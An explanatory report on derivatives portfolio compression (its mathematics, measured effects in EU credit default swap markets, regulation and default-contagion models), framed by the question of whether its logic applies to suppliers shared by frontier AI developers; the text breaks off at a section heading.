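# Financial Network Compression and the Shared Suppliers of Frontier AI Developers

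## Derivatives dealers, AI developers and the suppliers they share

In portfolio compression, banks and other derivatives traders cancel contracts that offset one another. This reduces the total volume of contracts between them without changing the net amount each firm stands to owe or receive. Regulators came to support it after the 2007–08 financial crisis as a way to reduce risk. Developers of the most advanced AI models also have interconnected business relationships, and several depend on the same outside organisations to test their models, run their computers or supply their training data. The question here is whether the reasoning behind compression also applies to those suppliers.

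### Contracts between two banks

A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on something outside the contract, such as an interest rate, an exchange rate or whether a company defaults on its bonds. People use derivatives to pass on risks or take them on. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2025), which central banks own, stresses that derivatives redistribute risk but cannot remove it, because another party holds the opposite side of every position. The most common kind is the swap, in which two parties exchange streams of payments. For example, a company with a floating-rate loan might agree to pay a bank a fixed rate and receive a floating rate in return. A credit default swap works more like insurance. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays an agreed sum if a named borrower fails to repay its debts.

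Suppose an investor holds an airline's bonds and buys $100 million of this protection from Bank A. Bank A does not want to bet on the airline, so it buys the same protection from Bank B. Bank A is now a dealer, selling to one party, buying from another and earning the difference in price. If the airline stops paying, Bank A owes the investor $100 million and Bank B owes Bank A $100 million. Bank A's gross exposure, meaning the sum of all its contracts without offsetting opposite ones, is $200 million. Its net position, meaning what it owes minus what others owe it on the same kind of contract, is zero.

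A net position of zero protects Bank A against bad news about the airline only as long as Bank B pays. Suppose the airline collapses and Bank B defaults, meaning it fails to pay what its contracts require. If Bank B can pay only $40 million of the $100 million, Bank A still owes the investor the full sum and must cover the other $60 million from its own capital. Bankers call the risk of such a default counterparty risk, and Bank A's net position does not show it.

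Suppose a second investor buys $80 million of protection on the same airline from Bank B, and Bank B covers itself by buying $80 million from Bank A. The banks now have two opposite contracts with each other. Bank A's gross exposure has risen to $280 million and its net position to $80 million. Bank B's gross exposure is $260 million and its net position is $100 million. If the banks replaced both contracts with a single one, in which Bank B sold Bank A $20 million of protection, their gross exposures would fall to $120 million and $100 million, and their net positions would stay the same. Portfolio compression does this among many firms at once.

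The law often does part of this already between two banks. If one defaults, an enforceable netting agreement combines all the contracts between them into one claim, here $20 million. But this netting covers only the two banks. If Bank A owes Bank B, Bank B owes Bank C and Bank C owes Bank A, no two of them have debts to offset against each other, even if the whole circle would cancel out.

Such contracts accumulate because of how dealers trade. On an exchange, a trader who wants out of a position enters an equal and opposite trade, and the two cancel on the clearing house's books. Most derivatives trade "over the counter", directly between two parties. BIS notes that firms in this market often offset an old contract by adding a new one, which leaves the old contract on the books.

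Over-the-counter derivatives had a notional amount of $844.6 trillion at the end of 2025, according to ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), a research note from the industry's trade association. The notional amount is the face value that the parties use to calculate payments. The seller of a credit default swap might have to pay that amount, but the parties to an interest rate swap never exchange it. Interest rate swaps made up $545 trillion of the total, so the total greatly overstates what anyone could lose. Replacing every contract at market prices would have cost $22.8 trillion, and netting between pairs of firms reduced that to $3.4 trillion, before counting any collateral.

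According to BIS's *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* (2025), 65 large dealers account for 89% of the notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives. In *Compressing over-the-counter markets*, D'Errico and Roukny (2018) mapped the credit default swaps outstanding on one government's debt in April 2016 and found positions like Bank A's on a large scale. Dealers accounted for more than 95% of gross exposure, and their net positions averaged only about a fifth of their gross ones.

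### Contagion and common causes

Systemic risk is the risk that so many firms fail together that the whole system stops working. This can happen in two ways, and the comparison with AI suppliers depends on distinguishing them.

Contagion is failure that passes from one firm to another through the contracts between them. In the first version of the example, Bank B's default would cause Bank A to fail if Bank A had less than $60 million of capital. The investor would then lose money too, despite never having dealt with Bank B.

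In a common-cause failure, several firms fail at once because they depend on the same thing. After the second trade, both banks have sold more protection on the airline than they have bought. Its collapse costs Bank A $80 million and Bank B $100 million on the same day, even if each pays the other promptly and in full. Both losses come directly from the airline's collapse, not through any contract between the banks.

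Compression can reduce contagion, but not the direct losses from the airline's collapse, because those depend on net positions, which compression leaves unchanged. D'Errico and Roukny make the same point when they describe the aim of compression as reducing counterparty risk without changing market risk.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, give another reason to worry about common causes. They start from the premise that financial stability depends on trouble being mostly particular to one firm, so that it averages out over many. They argue that this premise weakens when many financial firms use AI agents (systems that take actions rather than only making predictions) that run on the same underlying model. A common cause can also lead to contagion. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) models a security breach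 at an AI vendor that serves many banks, where the harm begins at the vendor and then spreads through the banking system. Both works concern banks that buy AI, but the companies that make the AI also share dependencies.

The crisis of 2007–08 drew attention above all to contagion. The derivatives market had grown largely out of sight, and many payment obligations were missing from the balance sheets that supervisors read. A dealer with a modest net position might have large contracts with every other dealer, and outsiders had no good way to tell who would bear the loss if it defaulted. Griffith recounts in *Clearinghouse Hope or Hype?* that policymakers blamed much of the crisis on derivatives and quickly settled on central counterparties, clearing houses that become buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer. In a speech, Peirce (2018), a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange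 Commission, traced the programme to the G20 summit in Pittsburgh in September 2009, where leaders agreed to move standardised contracts onto exchanges or electronic platforms. Central clearing reduced the number of direct contracts through which a default could spread between dealers, and regulators later backed compression too. By 2016 the notional amount of credit derivatives had fallen to less than a sixth of its peak, which the BIS attributes partly to these efforts to cut counterparty risk.

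### What AI developers buy from outside

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They do much of the work themselves and buy the rest from suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive public map of these relationships. It started with 36 model providers and used an automated search of more than 13,000 public documents to find some 9,700 organisations connected with them. The map leaves out private deals and is densest around the big developers because the search started there, so it is better evidence that a relationship exists than that one does not.

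Here, a shared supplier is a company or institute that provides evaluation, hosting or data to more than one frontier developer.

Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves, including whether it could help with an attack or evade its developer's control. METR, a non-profit research organisation, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. Four developers took part in one exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the exercise involved access to the most capable internal models at all four. The US government also tests models, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The news site MeriTalk reported that CAISI signed agreements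 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, in addition to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Outside evaluators still do the smaller part of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests, and found that developers had carried out 68% of them themselves. The outside organisations were few, and the same ones worked with multiple developers. The count treats a quick benchmark and a month of expert probing as equal, and it covers only what developers and funders disclose, so the percentage is a poor guide to how much anyone relies on the outside work. That reliance may be considerable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Evaluators are also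 unusual suppliers because they judge their customers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers largely decide what gets tested, who tests it and what the public learns.

Hosting means providing the computers. Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train a model and more to run it for users, and many rent at least part of that capacity in someone else's data centres. Cen and colleagues give Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as the main examples and place them between the chip makers and the model developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are also among the 36 model providers from which the map began, so a developer may rent its computers from a competitor.

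Data suppliers provide the material that models learn from. They now recruit people to produce much of it by writing example answers, labelling data or choosing the better of two responses. For specialised subjects, these people may be lawyers, doctors or programmers. Cen and colleagues name Scale AI and Mercor as examples of such suppliers.

Developers have good reason to use specialists like these, who are usually better and cheaper at their one task than a developer starting from nothing. Cen and colleagues accept this but warn that the dependencies that make the industry efficient also create chokepoints, where trouble at one organisation can spread to the whole system. *AI Supply Chains*, a talk on the same theme, illustrates this with a cartoon in which all modern digital infrastructure rests on one small block, a project that somebody in Nebraska has thanklessly maintained since 2003.

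### From bank contracts to AI suppliers

If banks became safer by cancelling contracts with one another, would AI developers become safer by sharing fewer suppliers? Such a change, called consolidation here, would move several developers' work from many suppliers to fewer.

Having fewer suppliers would mean fewer organisations to supervise and fewer outsiders with access to unreleased models. Compression therefore has some surface appeal, and a regulator who had watched it spread through finance might see the same clutter in the test agreements, cloud leases and labelling contracts around the big AI developers. The word "redundant" also makes the two cases sound more alike than they are. D'Errico and Roukny call the trades that compression removes "redundant" because other contracts running the opposite way cancel them out. Engineers use the word for backups, such as a second data centre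 that can take over when the first fails, and a backup is valuable only because it is available when needed.

It is also less clear what failing together would mean for developers than for banks, which fail when they cannot pay. Judging only from what each supplier does, developers who share a host could all lose the ability to train or serve their models for hours or days. A fault in purchased data might pass into every model whose developer bought it, perhaps unnoticed. An evaluator with a blind spot could miss the same dangerous behaviour at four companies, and all four would carry on unaware of it.

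No published proposal appears to apply the reasoning behind portfolio compression to the number of suppliers AI developers should have. The closest is *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which takes six mechanisms from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the crisis, and looks for a counterpart to each in the oversight of AI developers. Mehta wants a central coordinator to monitor the channels that link developers, including common cloud providers, shared evaluation suites and overlapping sources of training data. He compares these channels to loans between banks and to assets that many banks hold, so his description covers both contagion and common-cause failure. A shared cloud provider looks much more like a commonly held asset, a kind of link that compression does not remove, though this is an inference from Mehta's list that he does not draw himself. He treats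 shared suppliers as a risk to monitor and does not suggest reducing their number. He also concedes that the banking analogy fails in places, for example because AI capability has no accounting identity to audit.

Other work on AI borrows ideas about institutions from finance. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes an industry-run regulator modelled on the body that polices American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) compares developers who fund their own evaluators with bond issuers who pay for their own credit ratings. *Credit Network Modeling and Analysis via Large Language Models* (2025) combines AI and compression, but it applies AI to finance, using a language model to choose which circles of debt to cancel. The comparison this report tests therefore has no established advocate, and any extension of the financial results to AI suppliers is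 this report's own inference unless it is attributed to a named source.

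## How portfolio compression works and how much it removes

Two banks can net their contracts with each other on their own, because each knows everything the pair has traded. A circle of debts through three or more banks is harder to find, because Bank A knows what it owes Bank B but not what Bank B owes Bank C, and competitors do not like to show each other their contracts. Most compression therefore goes through a specialised company that sees every participant's contracts and tells each firm only how its own would change.

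### From submission to agreement

The industry calls a round of compression a "cycle" or a "run". "Run" is less confusing, because "cycle" is also the mathematical name for the circles of contracts that the provider looks for.

A compression run begins when firms send the provider the contracts they are willing to change and their tolerances, which are limits on the changes they will accept. A firm might refuse any new contract with a certain bank, or cap how much that bank may owe it. It also limits how far its market risk may move. In theory, compression leaves every net position unchanged, but real contracts differ in their dates and rates, so the positions seldom match exactly. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, allows for "no or minimal change in market risk" in its *Final Report on Post Trade Risk Reduction Services* (2024).

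The provider combines the submissions into a map of who owes what to whom, and an optimisation program works out which contracts to cancel, shrink or replace. The provider may then hold what the industry calls dress rehearsals, which D'Errico and Roukny describe in the 2018 preprint of their study. In these, it shows its clients a candidate solution and asks whether they would accept it. It may also bargain with a client whose tolerances prevent a larger reduction.

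Participants typically have several hours to check the final proposal, and as a rule they must accept all of it or none. If a firm accepted only part of it, some other firm's net position would change. If every participant consents, the old contracts end and the new ones begin in a single legal transaction. One firm can therefore stop the run for everybody, which worried some of the users IOSCO consulted. Providers replied that this was unlikely, and that they hold dry runs so that they can remove a firm with technical problems beforehand.

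Compression takes preparation, and a crisis may not leave time for it. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers was failing in 2008, market participants believed it was party to about $5 trillion of credit default swaps. D'Errico and Roukny cite a press report that an attempt to compress Lehman's contracts, which policymakers helped to organise, failed because of technical limits and lack of time.

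### The most that compression can remove

D'Errico and Roukny call the removable part of a market its excess. Let X be the market's total gross notional, counting each contract once, and let n(p) be the net position of firm p. Then:

Excess = X − ½ × the sum of |n(p)| over all firms

The vertical bars mean that a minus sign is dropped, so a net position of −15 counts as 15.

The second term is the smallest total that leaves every net position unchanged. Each contract is a debt for one firm and an equal claim for another, so all the net positions in a market add up to zero. A firm with a net position of 20 must owe at least 20, so the total can't be less than the sum of the positive net positions. The negative positions add up to the same amount in absolute value, which is why the formula takes half the sum of all the absolute values. Replacing every contract with new ones directly between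 net debtors and net creditors always achieves this minimum.

The 2018 preprint gives an example with four firms, i, j, k and l. Firm i owes j 5, j owes k 10, and k owes 20 to i and 10 to l, for a total of 45. The net positions, meaning what each firm owes minus what it is owed, are −15 for i, +5 for j, +20 for k and −10 for l. Their absolute values add up to 50. The excess is the total owed minus half of that sum, or 45 − 25 = 20.

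| Contract | Original | After conservative compression | After non-conservative compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| i owes j | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| j owes k | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| k owes i | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| k owes l | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| j owes i | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 45 | 30 | 25 |

Conservative compression can only shrink or cancel existing contracts. Here the debts from i to j, from j to k and from k back to i form a cycle, and the smallest of them is 5. Subtracting 5 from each debt leaves every net position unchanged, because each firm owes 5 less and is owed 5 less. The total falls to 30, which removes 15 of the 20 units of excess.

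This method cannot remove the other 5 units. Firm j now only pays and firm l only receives, so shrinking any contract would change some firm's net position. But k is still an intermediary, collecting 5 from j while owing 25 to i and l. Reducing the total to 25 requires non-conservative compression, which is also allowed to create contracts between firms that had none. In the last column, j owes i 5 directly, although i owed j before the run. Having j owe l 5 instead would work equally well, with k then owing i 15 and l 5. Either way, k no longer collects anything, so it is no longer an intermediary.

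D'Errico and Roukny prove that this holds in general. Non-conservative compression can always remove all the excess by leaving every firm purely a buyer or purely a seller, since a network without intermediaries has no excess. Conservative compression can remove excess only if the market contains a closed cycle. It cannot remove all the excess if some dealer both buys from customers and sells to them, because a chain that starts with one customer and ends with another is not a closed cycle.

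Dealers have commercial reasons to stop short of the minimum. In the earlier example, Banks A and B had each sold protection on an airline to one investor. After the banks net their contracts with each other, $200 million of protection remains, but the minimum is $180 million. Removing the last $20 million would require Bank B to sell that amount of protection directly to Bank A's investor. Bank A would lose part of a customer's business to a competitor, and the investor would depend on a bank it had not chosen.

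D'Errico and Roukny therefore add a hybrid method, which leaves customers' contracts unchanged but lets dealers freely rearrange their contracts with one another. They think most compression runs in practice are close to conservative, and they treat fully non-conservative compression mainly as a theoretical benchmark.

### Finding the best solution

The best conservative solution for a single cycle is simply to subtract the value of the smallest contract from every contract in the cycle. This removes that value multiplied by the number of contracts, so longer cycles remove more for the same smallest contract.

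Real markets have many cycles, and some share a contract. Suppose a cycle of three contracts and a cycle of four have one contract in common, and every contract is worth 10. Cancelling the shorter cycle first removes 30, but it also removes the shared contract, so the longer cycle can no longer be cancelled. Cancelling the longer cycle first removes 40. In a market with a hundred or more contracts, a program that cancels whatever cycle it finds next can easily remove much less than possible.

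D'Errico and Roukny avoid this by treating all the contracts at once as a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the goal and all the limits are simple sums. Write y(p,q) for what firm p owes firm q after compression. The problem is then to:

- minimise the sum of y(p,q) over all pairs of firms;
- keep, for every firm p, the total it owes minus the total others owe it equal to n(p);
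- keep every y(p,q) between a lower limit a(p,q) and an upper limit b(p,q).

The firms' tolerances set lower and upper limits on the size of each contract after compression. In conservative compression, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is the contract's existing size. Non-conservative compression has no upper limit. Finding the best solution within these limits is mathematically the same as finding the lowest-cost way to ship goods through a network, a problem for which efficient exact methods have long existed. Loosening the limits only adds options, so the best hybrid solution removes at least as much as the best conservative one, which removes at least as much as netting between pairs.

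Compression can pursue goals other than the smallest total. O'Kane (2017), in *Optimising the multilateral netting of fungible OTC derivatives*, proposed a family of algorithms that minimise the exposures between counterparties. In *Counterparty risk minimization*, O'Kane compared a linear version with a quadratic one, which adds up the squares of the exposures and so penalises large ones more heavily. If a firm could owe 10 to one counterparty or 5 to each of two, the total is 10 either way, but the sum of squares is 100 with one counterparty and 50 with two. A quadratic algorithm therefore tends to spread exposures over many smaller contracts. In O'Kane's simulations, the linear algorithm appeared to cancel more contracts outright, which is what firms in the industry want. His tests used artificial networks in which every bank traded with every other, whereas real derivatives markets are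 sparse and centre on a few dealers.

These methods assume that contracts are fungible, meaning that one can replace another. Credit default swaps on the same borrower with the same end date nearly meet this assumption. Interest rate swaps, which make up most of the market, fit it less well because the two parties can switch between paying and receiving during the life of the contract.

### Portfolio rebalancing

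Providers also offer a service called portfolio rebalancing, or counterparty risk optimisation, which adds contracts instead of removing them. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B, Bank B owes Bank C and Bank C owes Bank A $10 million each, but the contracts are too different to cancel. A rebalancing run could add a new $10 million contract in the opposite direction between each pair. Every bank takes on one new debt and one new claim of equal size, so its market risk stays the same. The two contracts between each pair now offset, so if one bank defaults, netting leaves little or nothing owing. However, the total notional has doubled from $30 million to $60 million.

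Firms do this largely to save on initial margin, the collateral that the parties to a derivative set aside in case one of them defaults. Lower exposure to each counterparty reduces the margin they need.

Rebalancing can also shift exposure towards weaker firms if the algorithm ignores size and credit quality, and the reduction in margin would not reveal this. IOSCO points out that large, creditworthy dealers usually have the biggest exposures to each other, while smaller firms have little exposure among themselves. Participants guard against such shifts by naming the counterparties they will accept and setting limits for each.

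### Excess in the European market

D'Errico and Roukny measured how much compression could remove from real markets, using the derivatives reports that EU law requires firms to file. Their results are in a November 2020 working paper that preceded their 2021 article in *Operations Research*. The data cover credit default swaps with at least one party in the EU, on 19 dates between October 2014 and April 2016. From about 7,300 borrowers, D'Errico and Roukny kept the 100 on which firms had traded most (43 governments, 27 financial firms and 30 other companies) and treated each as a separate market. Together these markets had a notional amount of €380–480 billion, about a third of the full dataset.

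The average market had 18 to 20 dealers and around 30 customers. About a tenth of the possible contracts between them existed, but the share among dealers was roughly three times as high. Contracts between dealers made up about 80% of the notional amount, and customers hardly ever traded directly with each other. Closed cycles form in dense groups of dealers like this.

Excess averaged between 73% and 78% of a market's notional amount, depending on the date. It varied widely between borrowers, from 40% to 91%. The working paper compares how much of that excess each method could remove:

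| Method | What may change | Average share of excess removed | Range across markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | Opposite contracts between the same two firms | 51–54% | 26–79% |
| Conservative | Any existing contract, downwards only | 83–86% | 49–99% |
| Hybrid | Contracts between dealers, freely | 88–90% | 57–99% |
| Non-conservative | Everything | 100% by definition | 100% |

Pairs of firms could have removed about half of the excess on their own. A provider that saw the whole market could have removed most of the rest without giving any firm a new counterparty. Allowing dealers to take on other dealers as new counterparties would have added only about five percentage points to the reduction.

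The 2018 preprint contains the same measurements, but its summary reports that conservative compression can remove "up to 98%" of the excess. That was the result in the most favourable market, and the average of about 84% is a better guide. Because this average is a share of the excess, not of the whole market, it must be multiplied by the average excess to give the cut in total notional. The result is somewhat over 60%, slightly less than the two-thirds given in the working paper. In the five largest markets, all for government debt, D'Errico and Roukny found that conservative compression could remove only 40–50% of the notional amount.

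If every pair of banks nets its contracts before a multilateral run, the total removed is smaller than with a multilateral run alone, by up to seven percentage points with the conservative method. This is because netting between two banks uses up contracts that could have closed a longer cycle. Cancelling 10 from each contract in a cycle removes 20 from the market if the cycle has two contracts, but 30 if it has three.

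An actual run would probably remove less than these numbers. D'Errico and Roukny assumed that every firm takes part and submits every contract, but real providers see only what their clients choose to send, and some firms stay away because the savings would not justify the effort. However, many dealers were already compressing regularly by 2014, so the measured excess is what earlier runs had left or what had built up again since. The markets may have contained more before those runs.

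The notional amount of credit default swaps fell 86% between the crisis and mid-2018. The measurements show that compression could explain a large share of this fall, as D'Errico and Roukny conclude in the abstract of the journal article. But they calculated how much compression could remove and did not measure how much it actually removed. A fall in trading would also have made the market smaller.

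### Volumes and motives

Providers and clearing houses report very large totals. LCH, a clearing house in London, compressed about 13 million trades with a notional amount of $2.4 quadrillion between January 2016 and October 2019. That is nearly three times the size of the entire over-the-counter market at the end of 2025, because it adds up reductions over almost four years, during which dealers kept entering new contracts. In 2018 alone, LCH's service for interest rate swaps compressed the equivalent of 72% of the notional amount it cleared. These figures came from the EU's markets regulator, and IOSCO was still quoting them in November 2024. IOSCO found that authorities receive very little data on compression, and that the reports they do get seldom show which trades belonged to the same run.

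Banks compress partly because of rules introduced after the financial crisis. One of these, the leverage ratio, requires a bank to hold capital in proportion to its total exposures, with no discount for safer ones. Derivatives count towards that total partly through their gross notional amount. A dealer whose contracts mostly cancel out may need capital for positions that carry little market risk, and compression frees that capital. D'Errico and Roukny consider capital and margin requirements the main reason compression spread.

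Compression also reduces daily work. The two parties to every contract must check it against each other's records, value it and settle payments until it ends, sometimes for decades. Having fewer contracts means fewer payments, fewer chances of a mistake and less to sort out if a dealer fails.

A run done for these reasons does not necessarily make the financial system safer. Some users told IOSCO that reducing notional amounts or margin may satisfy a rule without reducing economic risk. According to the 2018 preprint, lowering the capital a dealer needs has both benefits and risks. The dealer can trade more cheaply, which helps its customers, but it has a thinner cushion against losses. Whether compression reduces the losses from a default depends partly on which firm defaults and how much its creditors recover.

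### The duty to consider compression

EU law requires firms with 500 or more uncleared over-the-counter contracts with the same counterparty to examine, at least twice a year, whether a compression exercise would reduce their counterparty risk. If it would, they must take part in one. A firm that decides against it must be able to give its regulator a reasonable explanation. Swiss law has a similar duty with the same threshold, and US regulators require swap dealers to have written procedures for periodic compression.

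D'Errico and Roukny criticise the EU's threshold of 500 contracts with one counterparty because it focuses attention on pairs of firms and may encourage them to net bilaterally first, which leaves less for a multilateral run to remove. They suggest a measure based on the ratio of net to gross positions instead. Under that measure, a dealer with 400 contracts with each of ten banks, most of them offsetting, would have a strong reason to compress, even though it falls below the EU's threshold with every bank.

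The EU has since changed a different part of the rules. Its derivatives law requires firms to send certain standardised contracts to a clearing house, and new contracts created by a compression or rebalancing run could trigger that requirement. ESMA's *Regulatory Standards on the requirements for Post-Trade Risk Reduction services* (2026), a consultation paper from the EU's markets regulator, explains that providers often avoided this by using complex products that firms did not have to clear. That excluded firms without the expertise to handle those products.

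Since 24 December 2024, contracts from such runs have been exempt from the clearing obligation under the conditions in ESMA's *Article 4b post trade risk reduction*. The provider must be independent of the participants. The run must reduce risk in every portfolio submitted, leave market risk unchanged and be accepted in full. A provider whose runs create new contracts must also carry out regular compression so that contracts created by rebalancing do not accumulate.

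ESMA was legally required to submit detailed standards for the exemption by 25 December 2025, but it did not publish its proposals for comment until 26 February 2026. It expected to send a final version to the European Commission in the fourth quarter of 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on draft RTS to further detail the new EMIR* (2026) describes separate amendments to the regulation that contains the 500-contract rule. Those amendments concern the thresholds above which firms must clear their derivatives, not compression.

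### A service with few providers

Only a few companies worldwide offer compression and rebalancing. In 2018 D'Errico and Roukny listed TriOptima, LMRKTS, Markit, Catalyst and SwapClear among the most active. In July 2025 OSTTRA (2025) announced that its rebalancing service, triBalance, was the only one in the EU approved under the new clearing exemption.

IOSCO attributes the small number of providers mainly to network effects. A provider with more clients sees more contracts, finds more cycles and can offer each client a larger reduction, so clients prefer the provider with the most clients. A new provider also has to fit its runs into banks' schedules. Runs take place on dates fixed in advance, usually between once a week and once a month depending on the product, and some banks can manage only one run a month.

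The same concentration makes the providers hard to judge. Their algorithms are proprietary, and IOSCO describes them as a black box to both users and regulators. Providers say that a "fairness function" spreads the benefits among participants, but their presentations did not give IOSCO a detailed understanding of how it works. Users checked costs and results but showed little interest in how the algorithms worked, and they generally thought that further investigation would be unproductive. IOSCO suspects that users have less incentive to look closely because they have so few alternatives.

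A technical failure at a provider could cancel or delay a run for all its clients at once. IOSCO warns that in extreme cases this could affect trading or the capital and credit available to clients. Providers say clients could easily move to a competitor, but clients are less sure, because each provider uses its own file formats and a bank would have to adapt and test its systems first. Large banks often use more than one provider, partly for resilience, while most smaller users have only one. Regulators who answered IOSCO's survey also mentioned "multiple redundant or overlapping services" as a protection against outages.

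## When compression reduces losses in a default and when it adds to them

A compression run changes who owes whom but leaves every firm's net position the same. As long as every firm can pay, nobody gains or loses from the change. When a firm defaults, the loss falls on the firms that still have claims on it, and the run may have changed which firms those are. Researchers study this effect by applying a shock, such as a sudden fall in the value of one bank's assets, to a model of a banking network and comparing which banks default with and without compression.

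### How the models work out who can pay

The calculation is circular. What A can pay may depend on what C pays A, which depends on what B pays C, which depends on what A pays B. Most of the literature uses a solution that Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published in 2001. Each bank in their model has debts to other banks, claims on other banks, and outside assets, meaning everything else it could use to pay, such as cash. A bank that can pay its debts in full does so. A bank that can't pays out all it has and gives each creditor the same percentage. Every bank must therefore satisfy:

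Total paid by a bank = the smaller of (what it owes) and (its outside assets + what other banks pay it)

Amini and Minca (2020), in *Clearing financial networks*, describe the solution as a fixed point, a set of payments that satisfies this rule for every bank at once. One way to find it is to assume that every bank pays in full, then reduce the payments of any bank that is short of money to what it has. Those reductions may leave other banks short, so the calculation repeats until no payment changes.

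Veraart and Zhang (2025), in *Post-trade netting and contagion*, call a default fundamental if the bank could not pay its debts even when everyone else paid it in full. All other defaults are contagious. Fundamental defaults depend only on a bank's outside assets and net position, which compression does not change. Compression can therefore reduce or increase losses only through contagion.

In Eisenberg and Noe's model, a defaulting bank passes everything it has left to its creditors. But real defaults destroy value through legal fees, hurried asset sales and contracts that end early. Rogers and Veraart added these costs to the model in 2013. In their version, a defaulting bank can use only a fraction α of its outside assets and a fraction β of what other banks pay it. When α and β are equal, their common value is the recovery rate, the share of a defaulting firm's remaining assets that its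 creditors receive. *Credit Freezes, Equilibrium Multiplicity, and Optimal Bailouts in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2020) cites estimates of 56–57% from research on bankruptcies.

### A default among five banks

The following network is invented, and its Banks A and B are different from those in the airline example. A fifth bank, E, owes nothing and so cannot default.

| Bank | Outside assets | Debts |
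|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 to B and 10 to D |
| B | 3 | 10 to C |
| C | 0 | 10 to A |
| D | 1 | 8 to E |

The first case assumes full recovery, meaning that a default destroys nothing. A has 5 of its own and receives 10 from C, so it can pay only 15 of the 20 it owes. It pays 75% of each debt, or 7.5 each to B and D. B then has 10.5, enough to pay C in full, and C passes the 10 on to A. D has 8.5, pays the 8 it owes E and has 0.5 left, so only A defaults.

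Now suppose the three banks had cancelled the cycle from A to B to C and back to A before the shock, which is conservative compression. The remaining debts are 10 from A to D and 8 from D to E. A has only its own 5 and pays all of it to D. D then has 6 but owes 8, so it defaults as well and E receives 6.

A is 5 short of what it owes in both cases. Without compression, B and D each lose 2.5. Compression removes B's claim on A, which would have paid only 7.5, and also removes B's own debt of 10. B therefore ends with 3 instead of 0.5, and D loses the full 5.

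Amini and Minca describe this effect in terms of seniority, the order in which creditors are paid. Creditors outside a netting arrangement can become "de facto junior" because the arrangement settles the insiders' claims first. In one of Amini and Minca's examples, customers who rank ahead of the banks receive the full $60 they are owed without netting, $30 if a clearing house nets the banks' debts, and an amount in between if the banks use compression.

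The five-bank example turns out differently if defaulting banks pay nothing. Without compression, when A defaults, B loses the 10 that A owes it and cannot pay C from its own 3. C then has nothing to pay A. D has only 1, so it cannot pay E. A, B, C and D all fail. If A, B and C had cancelled the cycle, B and C would have no debts left and would survive, but A and D would still fail.

Between these extremes, the outcome depends on the recovery rate:

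| Recovery rate | Defaults without compression | E receives | Defaults with compression | E receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | A | 8.00 | A, D | 6.00 |
| 90% | A, B, C, D | 5.64 | A, D | 4.95 |
| 56% | A, B, C, D | 1.58 | A, D | 2.13 |
| 0% | A, B, C, D | 0.00 | A, D | 0.00 |

When the recovery rate is above about 93%, the cycle shares the loss, so compression adds a default. Below that, A pays too little to keep B solvent, so the cycle spreads the failure and compression saves two banks. But E, which is outside the cycle, receives less with compression until the recovery rate falls to about 83%. A regulator who counted defaults and one who looked at losses outside the cycle would therefore disagree about whether compression helps in the 90% row.

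### When compression cannot cause a default

In *When does portfolio compression reduce systemic risk?*, Veraart (2022) proved that compression can do harm only if at least one participating firm defaults. The five-bank example meets this condition because A took part in the compression. Harm here means that a bank defaults that would have survived without compression. By the same definition, compression "reduces" systemic risk whenever it causes no new default, even if it prevents none.

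Veraart and Zhang show that if every participant survives, compression does not change who defaults. Participants who can pay in full do so, and cancelling a cycle among them reduces what each one pays and receives by the same amount. They have as much money left as before, so their payments to everyone else do not change. For the same reason, compression can save a bank only if some participant would have defaulted without it. Csáji, Mateiu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Optimal Portfolio Compression for Priority-Proportional Clearing with Defaulting Costs* that no conservative compression can keep every bank solvent unless every bank could have stayed solvent anyway.

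Veraart and Zhang find this reassuring, because a run cannot do harm if all the firms that take part are still sound after the shock. But nobody knows at the time of the run which firms will be. A may have had plenty of cash on the day it cancelled its contracts with B and C, so screening participants lowers the chance of harm without removing it.

Veraart proved that when recovery is zero, conservative compression never causes a new default, even if participants fail. A bank that would have survived without compression is freed from some debts and loses claims with the same face value. Any claims on defaulting banks were worth nothing, so the bank gives up no more than it gains and must still be solvent. The other creditors of a defaulting bank cannot lose from the change, as D did, because they would have received nothing from it anyway.

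This guarantee does not extend to non-conservative compression, which can give a firm a claim on a weaker counterparty. Suppose P owes Q 10, Q owes R 10 and R owes 5 to a customer outside the compression run. Q has 10 in cash, and P and R have none. If P defaults, Q can still pay R from its own cash, and R can pay the customer. If compression had already removed Q because its claim and debt offset each other, P would owe R directly. P's default would then cause R to default too, because Q would keep its 10 instead of paying R.

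Non-conservative compression removes every contagious default if all firms in the network take part and it eliminates all the excess. Each firm then only pays or only receives, and a firm that owes nothing cannot default, though it can still lose money. In the five-bank example with full recovery, this compression would leave A owing 2 to D and 8 to E. Only A would default, but E would receive just 4, compared with 6 after conservative compression and 8 without compression. Veraart and Zhang think full participation is unlikely in practice. If customers stay out of the compression, a dealer can still default on its payments to them because of losses elsewhere.

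### Payment freezes and delays

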